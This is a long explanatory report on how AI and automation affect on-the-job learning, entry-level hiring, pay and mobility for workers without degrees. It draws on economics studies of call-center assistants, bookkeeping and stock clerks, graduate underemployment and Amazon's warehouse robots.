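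Afrouzi and colleagues find that a fall in the price of technology can increase or reduce how much workers learn. While technology is expensive, a lower price mainly encourages managers to create new tasks, and workers learn more. Once it is very cheap, a further fall mainly leads firms to automate. Eventually machines do every task that workers used to do, and workers stop learning.

Surprisingly, this end point is efficient. A planner who took full account of learning would automate less than firms do at intermediate technology prices, but would also let worker learning end once technology became cheap enough. This is probably because keeping people on tasks that machines can do almost for free sacrifices a lot of output to build skills that are no longer worth much.

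"Efficient" here means only that total consumption over time is as high as possible, regardless of who gets it. In this model, when machines do all the workers' tasks, everyone becomes a manager, even people who have just started work, so the result offers little reassurance for a cashier who could not get a manager's job.

### A tax and a subsidy

At prices where firms automate too much, Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits that firms make from automated tasks and subsidizing what they spend on creating and maintaining new ones. The tax and the subsidy have the same rate:

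rate = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1).

Here κ measures the learning that firms ignore. If κ is 0.1, the planner decides whether to automate a task as though a worker cost 10 percent less than her wage, because her work also builds skill. η measures how slowly the value of extra output falls as a firm produces more of the same thing. With η = 4, as in the paper's numerical example, the rate is 27 percent.

A tax on all AI could backfire, since managers use AI to create new tasks as well as to automate old ones. A wage subsidy would encourage firms to create more new tasks and automate fewer old ones, but it would also lead them to produce too much in the tasks that people already do.

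The main practical difficulty is telling the two uses apart. An insurer might use one AI system both to answer billing calls and to design new services, and it would have a strong incentive to report the whole cost as spending on new services. The tax authority would also need an estimate of κ, which the model does not supply for any real industry. Ide suggests similar measures, including taxes on some uses of entry-level automation and subsidies for junior positions with good mentors, but only where there is evidence that a particular tool is weakening learning.

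### Lower pay now for higher pay later

Automation can reduce learning even if workers can borrow freely and employers take everything into account. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) assumes that people can do senior work only after they have done junior work. Automating junior tasks lowers the pay of juniors and raises the pay of seniors, who become relatively scarce. Suppose this cuts a career's pay by $5,000 this year and raises it by $5,000 in 20 years' time. At an interest rate of 10 percent, roughly the rate on an unsecured loan, the later $5,000 is worth only about $740 today. Some people will therefore choose work that needs no experience, and the next generation will have fewer experienced workers.

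When the new machines save employers only a little money, the loss of experience outweighs the saving and long-run output falls, but larger savings outweigh the loss. For US industrial robots, which cut costs by about 30 percent, the three economists calculate that output rose by about 2.6 percent and would have risen by 3.5 percent if workers had not turned away from careers that require experience.

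They also compared US industries between 1970 and 2020 by how much more exposed younger workers' tasks were to robots than older workers' tasks. Where this gap was one standard deviation larger, employment fell by about 10 percent more, the workforce aged, and pay rose faster as workers gained experience. These results fit the theory. Because robots do physical work, this evidence is also closer to the jobs of workers without degrees than examples from law firms are. But the study measured employment, age and pay, so it does not show directly that anyone learned less.

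The model also weakens the case for intervention. Because its economy is efficient, any policy that prevented the fall in output would make somebody worse off. The most obvious loss would fall on experienced workers, because automation raises their pay after they have already got through the low-paid years.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo examine when it is still profitable for employers to train beginners. With AI, a beginner has to know more before she is useful, but fully trained workers may also become more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, employers have less knowledge to sell to beginners, training gets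 shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

If a novice who can just outperform AI produces $50,000 worth of work a year, a trained worker would have to produce more than $136,000 worth for the guarantee to hold. A lawyer or an investment banker might produce that much, but a customer-service representative almost certainly would not. Training her could still be worthwhile, because falling short of the ratio does not make collapse certain. But jobs with a narrow range of skill have less protection in this model than the professions do.

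### Whether the models fit low-wage jobs

These models fit low-wage work badly. A cashier does not usually work next to an expert whose job she hopes to have one day. Her next step up is typically in another occupation and at another company, so her manager gains nothing from preparing her for it. She also accepts low pay mostly because she has no better offer, and only partly, if at all, in exchange for training.

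At the call-center turnover rate given earlier, χ is about 0.5 instead of 0.04. A learning rate of 2 percent then gives an average skill of 1.04, and a learning rate of 1 percent gives 1.02. Halving the learning rate hardly changes average skill because few people stay long enough to learn much. On this calculation, a call center would lose almost nothing by automating the tasks that teach beginners.

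But the formula treats people who leave as if they had retired. A representative who becomes a human resources assistant takes her skills with her, so the calculation leaves out what she and her next employer would lose.

All of this assumes that low-wage jobs teach something. Gottschalk's *Work as a Stepping Stone for Welfare Recipients* contrasts the view that such jobs lead to better ones with the view that each is the first in a series of dead-end jobs. If the second view is right, workers whose jobs AI took over would lose a wage but little training.

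### An experiment in Canada

Comparing the wages of people with more and less experience does not settle the question, because people who work more may differ in other ways, such as having better health or childcare. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Self-Sufficiency Project, avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen people a strong reason to work.

The participants were single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had been on welfare for about a year or more. Nearly all were women, and fewer than half had finished high school. Half of them could receive a subsidy for up to three years if they found full-time work within a year. A mother of one in New Brunswick could get $712 a month on welfare or earn $867 in a full-time job at the minimum wage, so she gained $155 by working. The subsidy added another $817.

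Card and Hyslop (2005) found, in *Estimating the Effects of a Time-Limited Earnings Subsidy for Welfare-Leavers*, that the offer of a temporary earnings subsidy for leaving welfare raised employment by about 14 percentage points after a year. The effect then faded and had disappeared by the 52nd month, when the last subsidies had ended. By then, people who had received the offer had worked 0.28 years more on average than those who had not.

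That extra work did not raise their wages. Most of the additional jobs paid within a dollar an hour of the minimum wage, and pay for the extra hours did not appear to rise over the four years. In the 52nd month, average wages were about 2 percent lower in the group with the offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also shows why ordinary comparisons can mislead. When Card and Hyslop compared participants who had worked for different lengths of time, each extra year of work was associated with about 5 percent higher wages. When they used only the extra work caused by the random offer, the estimate was slightly below zero, though too imprecise to rule out some benefit. Part of the 5 percent may therefore reflect existing differences between people who worked more and people who worked less, rather than what they learned on the job.

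This is weaker evidence against learning than it first appears. Participants already had about seven years of work experience, so another three months might not have taught them much. Card and Hyslop cite research by Gladden and Taber on less-skilled women, which suggests that three more months would raise wages by only 1 to 2 percent. The experiment was too small to detect such an effect reliably, because the average wage in each group was uncertain by about 1 percent. Yet over a full year the effect would be roughly 4 to 8 percent, a substantial gain for a low-paid worker.

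Riddell and Riddell raise a different objection, which is that governments changed their welfare policies during the project and this affected the people who had not received the offer. That group therefore no longer showed what would have happened without the subsidy if policies had stayed the same, so the two economists argue that the finding of no lasting effects needs reassessment.

The result also suggests only that a few more months in minimum-wage jobs do little for someone who has already worked for years. It does not show what an 18-year-old learns in her first job, or what a cashier learns when she moves into an office. If people learn most of what they can from working at a checkout in the first year or two, staying there longer will not raise their pay much, and reaching a gateway job becomes more important. In the research for ASPE mentioned earlier, low earners who moved to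 better firms gained more from each further year of experience, which is consistent with this.

### Skill or proof of reliability

A year at a checkout might help a worker even if she learned nothing, because it shows the next employer that she turned up on time, handled money honestly and did not get fired. Economists call this a signal, because it reveals something about her that was already true.

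Suppose 70 percent of first-time job applicants are reliable, and that each year 90 percent of reliable workers keep their jobs, compared with 30 percent of unreliable ones. An employer who knows nothing else about an applicant should put the chance that she is reliable at 70 percent. If she has kept a job for a year, the chance rises to about 88 percent (0.63 / 0.72). After two years it is 95 percent, and after seven it is almost 100 percent. Employers therefore learn far more from a worker's first year than from any later one.

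The Canadian experiment also partly tests signaling. The project did not tell employers who was receiving the subsidy, so the extra work looked like any other on an application. If that work had made participants seem more reliable, more of them should have had jobs later. In the 52nd month, 41.7 percent of the group offered the subsidy were employed, compared with 41.6 percent of the others. Employers may already have learned most of what they wanted to know from participants' long work histories. But participants had also recently spent a year or more on welfare, so a new job might still have reassured employers, and there was no sign of this in the employment rates.

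How much workers stand to lose from AI depends on whether jobs teach skills or only prove reliability. Closing a call center would hurt its representatives in either case. In the earlier example, though, the call center keeps them and has software tell them what to say. If the job mattered because it taught skills, they have lost much of its value even though they are still employed. If it mattered as proof of reliability, they have lost little, because they still have to turn up and deal patiently with customers.

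Employers can also replace a signal more easily than a skill. They could rely on references, trial periods or tests, and the total loss to the economy might be small. But they could also rely more on degrees, which would shut out the workers who most need another way to prove themselves. AI may also weaken the signal in the jobs that remain. A manager who judges representatives by their case notes learns less about them when software writes the notes.

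Ide thinks skill is an important part of the explanation for the professions, because a worker's first employer affects her earnings for so long. A signal should matter less as later employers see her work. For low-wage jobs, the best clue may be the Brookings comparison described earlier, in which retail salespeople moved up about twice as often as personal care aides on similar pay. Looking after a frail person at home demands at least as much reliability as working in a shop, so reliability alone cannot easily explain the gap. Salespeople may learn more skills that office employers will pay for, although people who choose sales may also differ from people who choose care work.

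## How AI could open better jobs to less-trained workers

AI can take tasks away from beginners, but it can also give them knowledge that would otherwise take years to pick up. For this reason, the MIT economist David Autor thinks AI could let people without elite training do some of the work now done by doctors, engineers and other experts.

Many jobs pay well because they involve decisions that few people can make, such as working out why a machine has failed or which patient needs a specialist. Older software helped little with these decisions because programmers had to write out its rules in advance. AI learns from examples, so it can offer advice even where nobody can state the rules. A worker with sound basic training could use that advice to handle cases she now passes to someone more senior. Customers would pay less than they pay an expert, and she would earn more than she does now.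 Autor, quoted in Washington Monthly, suggests judging success by whether more people without four-year degrees do high-value work in fields such as health care, design and repair.

### AI that raises the value of what workers know

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to identify which kinds of AI would have this effect. They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, who need vocational training and federal certification and earn a median of $79,000 a year.

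One tool uses cameras and sensors to tell an untrained person what to do at each step of an aircraft repair. Airlines could then hire almost anybody who can use a screwdriver, and mechanics' pay would fall. A second tool advises trained mechanics on which tests to run and which repairs to make. Junior mechanics would learn faster and fix harder faults, though they would also compete with experienced colleagues for that work. A third teaches mechanics spacecraft maintenance, a growing field with very few qualified people.

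Acemoglu and colleagues call only the spacecraft tool unequivocally pro-worker, because it prepares people for new tasks without making anyone else's expertise less valuable. New tasks matter a great deal over decades, since more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that people doing new kinds of work earn a premium because their expertise is scarce. But after 1980, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require more education. A tool like the mechanics' adviser could therefore be more useful to a cashier, since most of the better jobs within her reach are ones that other people already do.

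Acemoglu and colleagues call technology "expertise-leveling" when it lets less expert workers do tasks that once required more expertise. With a pulse oximeter, for example, a medical technician can measure a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. This once required one person to draw blood, another to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

The three economists suspect that pro-worker AI has even more potential in jobs that don't require degrees than in conventional office work. Their real examples so far offer limited support for this. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has an assistant that helps electricians and engineers find faults. It reportedly halves the time engineers need to write a maintenance report, but that figure doesn't cover electricians, and there are no data on anyone's wages.

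The clearest result comes from hearing-impaired food-delivery couriers in China, who had to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Chen and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that these couriers completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that converted between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers began to outperform their hearing colleagues. The chatbot helped them do their existing job better, which is valuable, but it didn't move them up to a new one.

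Another tool guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that it is technically much like the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They consider the cleaning tool potentially pro-worker because its designers want to support workers' independence, but they admit that employers may find it more profitable to use it for control. Such cases make it easy to see why Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker" means.

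### What call-center agents gained from an assistant

The best-known evidence for Autor's argument comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version 2025) followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly between late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developer had trained the model further on past chats, marking those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

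Agents received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare changes among those who had it with changes among those who did not. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by 30 percent for less-skilled and less-experienced agents. The most skilled and experienced agents worked slightly faster at best, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

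Without the assistant, new agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached that rate in two months. Faster progress could make employers more willing to train people. In the previous section's invented example, cutting the training from three months to one would reduce the call center's cost from $6,000 to $2,000. A competitor could still hire the trainee away, but the call center would lose less money.

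Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages, when technical faults cut agents off from the assistant, to test whether agents were learning from its suggestions or only copying them. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, while those who often ignored them did not.

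A representative who uses software that suggests replies can therefore still learn something. But outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and the test measured only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. It is also unclear how much of the learning would help in another job, because knowing how to calm a customer is useful almost anywhere but knowing one company's payroll software is little use elsewhere. Representatives might also learn less from better assistants, since Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve.

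*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which tested an AI assistant for customer service agents who handle refunds, returns and similar requests. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents who had it finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

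Here too, the weakest agents gained most. Alibaba chose at random who got the assistant, so the weakest agents' gains cannot simply be a recovery from a bad spell. But the gap between the weakest and best agents narrowed partly because the best got worse. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem, apparently because using the assistant while handling several chats at once made these agents slower to reply.

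These results are about beginners and weak performers, who may or may not have degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on agents' experience, location and employer but not their education. Kanazawa and colleagues studied taxi drivers, who need no degree. An AI tool that suggested where to find passengers cut drivers' search time by 5 percent, and the least experienced benefited most. This is encouraging, but the gain is small and within one job.

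### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

If AI makes a job easier to do, more people can enter it, and its pay may fall. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with two office jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Both involved a lot of routine work, yet their pay and employment moved in opposite directions. Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
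|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over the simple parts of a bookkeeping clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left clerks with harder problems, such as accounts that do not match. A clerk who was weak at these problems could once get by because she spent much of her day on the simple tasks. After software took over those tasks, fewer people could do the job well, and those who could earned more.

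Software and handheld scanners took over the hard parts of a stock clerk's job, such as tracking goods and calculating prices. That left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Many more people could then take the job, and its pay fell.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in each task from its written description, assuming that rare, specialized words indicate specialized knowledge. Then they identified which tasks each occupation had lost and gained since 1977. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson 2026), a plain-language account of this research, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with 18 percent higher wages. Employment tended to fall in occupations where required expertise rose and to grow where it fell.

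Losing tasks also reduced employment, whether the tasks were hard or easy. So when AI takes over a hard task, more people can do the job, but there is less work to do. The number of openings could rise or fall.

Another possible explanation for the bookkeepers is that software made each one so productive that companies needed fewer of them, however many people were qualified. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices, though they acknowledge that it is plausible. The difference matters to anyone trying to move up, because training would have helped more people become bookkeepers if too few were qualified, but would mostly have produced more applicants for the same jobs if companies needed fewer bookkeepers.

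### When an easier step is also a lower one

A worker earning $11 an hour, in the table's inflation-adjusted dollars, would have gained $3.30 an hour by becoming a stock clerk in 1980, but only $1.43 in 2018. For someone already earning $13, becoming a stock clerk would have meant a raise in 1980 but a pay cut in 2018. Yet the number of stock clerk jobs nearly tripled over this period. Bookkeeping clerk jobs fell by almost a third, while the raise an $11 worker would get from taking one grew from $2.07 to $7.17.

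Multiplying the raise by the number of jobs gives a rough measure of the total gain available to workers. By this measure, the gain from stock clerks' jobs rose by about a fifth for workers earning $11 but fell by about half for those earning $12. Opening a job to more people at lower pay therefore mainly helps the lowest-paid workers.

Taxi driving changed in a similar way when ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Many of the newcomers presumably had no better offer, so they gained even as existing drivers lost. Their gain may not last, because autonomous taxis are spreading. Once technology has removed the need for expertise in a job, the simpler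 work that remains may be easier to automate.

An AI assistant that gives beginners a veteran's knowledge would make customer service more like stock work, with easier entry and lower pay, while a chatbot that answers the simple questions would make it more like bookkeeping. At Alibaba both happen at once. Every customer starts with a chatbot, and human agents take the cases it cannot resolve.

For AI to open better jobs to less-trained workers, it would have to take over the difficult parts of those jobs. Employers seem to be starting with the easy parts, and most of the evidence so far resembles the bookkeeping case. This includes the German managers' preference for using AI on standardized tasks and Payscale's findings on pay for new service staff. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) also describes research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on job advertisements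 in 39 countries, which found that wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

Even that could help some newcomers, because people find different tasks difficult. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model what happens when language models automate information processing in office jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office job is half record-keeping and half dealing with customers. A cashier who would produce $10 an hour keeping records and $24 dealing with customers would average $17. If she earns $18 at the checkout, she has no reason to move. Once AI keeps the records, she can spend all her time in the office with customers and produce $24 an hour. A colleague who produces $24 at record-keeping and $14 with customers drops from an average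 of $19 to $14, and may leave.

In Freund and Mann's projections, people who switch into these jobs gain the most, because their weakness at processing information no longer keeps them out. But the model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so newcomers cannot push pay down, although they do in Autor and Thompson's model. It also assumes people can enter whichever occupation suits them best. The projections therefore show who would become better suited to office work, but not whether employers would hire them.

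### When AI can do the job alone

The AI assistants at Alibaba and the software company could only make suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, examines why this matters. In its model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable people, while AI that can also work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable.

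For example, suppose an insurer's phone representative can solve six of every ten calls alone and nine with an AI's advice. If the AI cannot answer calls itself, the insurer still needs a person on every call, and the representative's output rises by half. If the same AI can answer calls for $5 an hour and still solve nine in ten, the insurer has little reason to pay her much more than $5 an hour for this work. Someone who can solve the tenth call benefits, because she can handle the calls that many cheap AI agents cannot solve.

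The payroll records described earlier fit this distinction, because young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI was used to automate work, but not where it was used to complement workers. Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so keeping it as an assistant would protect less knowledgeable workers but leave the economy producing less.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful for collaboration than for automation in most expert work, because automation, unlike advice, has to be almost flawless. That argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and it was never very strong for simple customer questions, where mistakes usually do little harm. They also think companies have reasons to automate even when collaboration would be more productive. A manager may want to depend less on workers who can bargain for higher pay, and AI developers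 have built their businesses around selling automation.

### Openings, licenses and degrees

An employer whose agents solve more problems per hour may need fewer agents, as in the earlier example of the 100 representatives. The software company's newer agents also became less likely to quit once they had the assistant, which is good for them but leaves fewer vacancies for the next beginners.

On the other hand, the assistant could lead employers to choose beginners over veterans. Suppose a veteran earns $20 an hour and solves 2.5 problems in that time, at a cost of $8 each. A beginner who earns $16 an hour and solves 1.8 costs the company almost $9 per problem. If the assistant makes her 30 percent faster and does nothing for the veteran, her cost per problem falls below $7. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labor or the kinds of people the company hired,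 so they could not tell which effect was larger.

Steele and Cruz summarize a study by Kharazian and colleagues of hiring at nearly 22,000 firms. Among firms that had begun paying for AI tools, the third that spent the most per employee increased their staff by 10.2 percent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles, including sales and customer service. The others showed no clear change. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused the growth, because even the highest spenders paid only about $33 a month per employee. A company that is already expanding has more money for software and more positions to fill.

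The law may bar people from jobs that AI enables them to do. Nurse practitioners can handle many tasks that once required a doctor, yet the American Medical Association has for decades opposed giving them wider powers. Acemoglu and colleagues expect more of these disputes as AI helps less expert workers compete with established ones. In aircraft maintenance, uncertified mechanics have to work under a certified one, however capable their software is. Relaxing such rules would let more people into these jobs, but it might also lower the pay, which the rules help to keep high.

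Employers can also keep asking for degrees after AI has made a job easier. They may rely on degrees more, because a job that more people can do attracts more applicants, and requiring one is a quick way to shorten the list.

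## Manual jobs: more applicants and more machines

A cashier who lacks the degree needed for an office job can still look for manual work. Language models cannot stock shelves, wire houses or lift patients out of bed. Nearly four in five US workers without four-year degrees work outside the occupations that Heck and colleagues rate as highly exposed to AI. In the payroll records described earlier, young workers' employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent after ChatGPT's release. Most low-skilled workers therefore seem sheltered from AI, at least for now.

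Some of this work is also in demand. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, writes that the need for skilled labor is growing because of the construction of data centers, solar installations and housing, and because older tradespeople are retiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to add about 77,000 jobs for electricians between 2024 and 2034, and about 740,000 for home health and personal care aides, who earn far less.

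Even a job that AI cannot do may get worse. People shut out of office work may compete for it, which would push down its pay or make it harder to get. Robots may also take over tasks that language models cannot do.

### Graduates moving down the ladder

This kind of competition may have happened before. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that US demand for skilled office and professional work stopped rising around 2000, when the technology boom ended, and then fell. In their account, highly educated workers moved into less skilled jobs and displaced people with less education.

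Their explanation treats much skilled work as an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies build ten new computer systems a year for ten years. Each system takes ten graduates one year to build and one graduate to maintain from then on. In the tenth year, 100 graduates are building systems and 90 are maintaining the earlier ones. In the eleventh year, companies have all the systems they want and need only 100 graduates, all for maintenance. They are using more systems than ever, but the number of graduates they need has fallen from 190 to 100.

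The losses then spread to manual workers. Suppose there are 100 workers, of whom 30 have professional jobs, 40 have office or sales jobs and 30 have manual jobs. If ten professional jobs disappear, ten graduates take office jobs, and the ten people they displace take manual jobs. Unless employers create more manual jobs, ten of the original manual workers end up without work.

Employers might create more manual jobs if pay fell. Suppose 100 people do manual work in a town and ten more start looking for it. If employers hire 5 percent more people for every 10 percent cut in pay, pay has to fall by about 20 percent for all 110 to have jobs. If they hire 20 percent more for the same cut, pay has to fall by only about 5 percent. The minimum wage may prevent even the smaller cut, and employers would then choose among the applicants.

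Growth in manual employment is therefore weak evidence that manual workers are doing well. The 10 percent rise in less exposed jobs could mean that employers wanted more nursing aides, or that more people couldn't find other work. Pay should rise in the first case and fall in the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed little compared with employment, so their data do not clearly support either explanation.

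Beaudry and colleagues find that graduates began displacing less educated workers before the 2008 financial crisis, and that this became more obvious afterwards. The size of the effect is uncertain, because imports from China also grew quickly after 2000 and would have hurt less educated workers even if no graduates had taken lower-skilled jobs. Demand for graduates fell in that period because a wave of investment was complete. AI could reduce demand by doing graduates' work, and graduates would again displace less educated workers.

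The investment argument also applies to electricians. They have plenty of work while companies build data centers, but a finished data center needs far fewer of them. Demand for their work depends on how fast companies build, so it could fall even as AI use grows.

### Whether graduates are moving down now

Economists call graduates underemployed if they work in jobs that typically do not require a degree. The New York Fed, which identifies those jobs using a Labor Department survey, put the underemployment rate of recent graduates at 42.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the highest since 2020. The rate was again 42.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while recent graduates' unemployment rate had fallen to 5.2 percent, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

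A higher figure, 52 percent, is also widely quoted. Wildavsky (2026) points out in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates* that it comes from a study that left out anyone who went on to a graduate or professional degree. This group, which the New York Fed includes, makes up 38 percent of all graduates, including the doctors and lawyers.

Underemployment among graduates, even at 42.5 percent, puts new pressure on workers without degrees only if it rises, and the Economic Policy Institute describes the increase over the past three years as slight. Suppose a group of young workers contains 40 graduates and 60 people without degrees. If underemployment among the graduates rises by 2.5 percentage points, one more graduate takes a job that one of the other 60 could have done. If AI took over enough professional work to raise it by 20 points, eight more graduates would take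 such jobs, equal to 13 percent of the jobs held by young people without degrees.

The effect also depends on which jobs the graduates take. Graduates count as underemployed in any job that does not require a degree, including some that pay well. One who works in a coffee shop competes with people looking for a first job, while one who becomes an executive assistant takes a position that a customer-service representative might have moved up to. Competition for office jobs may already be increasing, since Dominski and colleagues found more graduates in their thirties and forties in the occupations where young workers without degrees lost ground.

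Unemployment figures are harder to interpret. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added almost two percentage points to the recent graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

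The comparison with earlier summers is reassuring, but the comparison with young people without degrees is less so because it could miss the kind of displacement that Beaudry and colleagues describe. If ten graduates cannot find professional jobs and five of them take jobs that would have gone to people without degrees, each group has five more people out of work. If the groups are the same size, the gap between them does not change, even though AI has harmed both.

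Some people at the bottom may also stop looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, reports that the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for young graduates. Displacement by graduates could explain some of the fall, but most of the period came before generative AI. The fall means that the unemployment rate for 22- to 27-year-olds without degrees, which Wildavsky gives as 7.2 percent in mid-2026, understates how many are out of work.

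Dominski and colleagues found evidence of weaker hiring of young people without degrees in exposed occupations. Neither they nor Fairlie and Wu tested whether people shut out of office jobs have lowered pay in manual jobs or taken openings there. The case for worrying that manual workers will face more competition rests mainly on what happened after 2000.

### Retraining for manual work

Some young people are choosing practical work without first losing a job to AI. In a Pew Research Center poll that Yoder cites, 73 percent of US adults under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Enrollment is falling in computer science and rising in the health professions. The number of people aged 24 and younger in registered apprenticeships, which combine classes with paid work, rose 20 percent between 2022 and 2024.

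Yoder notes that researchers know little about how many of these people are changing their plans because of AI. The growth in apprenticeships was largely over before AI agents came into use, so other causes probably explain much of it. Some people who switch also don't compete with workers without degrees. Yoder describes a marketing student who became a third-grade teacher after seeing AI do tasks from his internship, and teaching generally requires a degree.

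An electrical contractor can take on only as many apprentices as its electricians can supervise. If a former office worker with good math grades applies for the same place as an 18-year-old with poor ones, the contractor will probably choose the office worker. More applicants could therefore make the trades harder to enter for people with the fewest alternatives, even while builders complain of worker shortages.

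### Robots in warehouses

Warehouse work is open to people with almost no experience, and Amazon is the clearest example of how robots are changing it. The company has more than 1 million robots and more than 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on BBC reporting. Most of the robots carry shelves of goods to workers.

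Robotic arms do some of the handling. Robin picks up parcels from a conveyor belt with eight suction cups, Cardinal stacks parcels weighing up to 50 pounds in carts, and Sparrow handles individual products. In a study by Amazon's robotics team, a machine-learning system gripped parcels successfully 93.73 percent of the time, compared with 92.28 percent for the best conventional method. The machine-learning system still failed about once in 16 attempts. An arm can try again, but a warehouse needs people to deal with the parcels the arm cannot manage.

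So far, these machines have changed jobs more than they have eliminated them. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarizes a Business Insider visit to a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods and sort parcels. The staff now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Amazon also planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holiday season, 20 percent more than the year before, in an otherwise weak seasonal job market (The Straits Times, *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season*, 2026). Growing sales can evidently create work faster than robots remove it, although seasonal hiring is a poor guide to permanent jobs.

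Amazon's longer-term plans, however, would reduce its need for new workers. Internal documents obtained by The New York Times in 2025 show that its robotics team aimed to automate 75 percent of the company's operations. TechSpot reports that this would let Amazon avoid filling 160,000 US positions by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033. The Times article, quoted by Picciano in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, put Amazon's US workforce at almost 1.2 million, more than three times as large as in 2018.

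These are jobs that Amazon would otherwise have added, so it could meet the target without dismissing anyone. Suppose robots let Amazon keep its US workforce at 1.2 million through 2033 instead of expanding it to 1.8 million, and half of its workers leave each year. It would then hire 600,000 replacements a year instead of 900,000. People looking for a first job would have a third fewer openings there, without any layoffs to draw attention to the change.

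Amazon also plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, in 2027. It began using Vulcan at warehouses in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes a document about an internal Amazon project to build such stations.

Such plans often change. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to a February 2026 note on the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay but is keeping the underlying technology. The robots already at work are therefore better evidence than the targets for 2033, but Amazon has deployed so many that dismissing the targets would be a mistake.

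Robots may also affect how much workers learn and how long they can do the job. Severe injuries were 40 percent less common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but minor injuries from repetitive strain were 77 percent more common, according to a 2025 study described in 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). In online posts, workers in robotic warehouses described the job as less physically demanding but faster, more repetitive and more mentally tiring. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, people who do a narrower range of tasks learn less. A picker who stands in one place while robots bring her shelves does a very narrow range of tasks.

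The maintenance jobs could let some of these workers move up to better jobs. Suppose robots remove 250 of the 1,000 picking jobs in a warehouse and create 50 jobs for technicians. The warehouse then employs 200 fewer people, but the 750 remaining pickers can aim for the technician jobs if Amazon trains them instead of hiring technicians from elsewhere.

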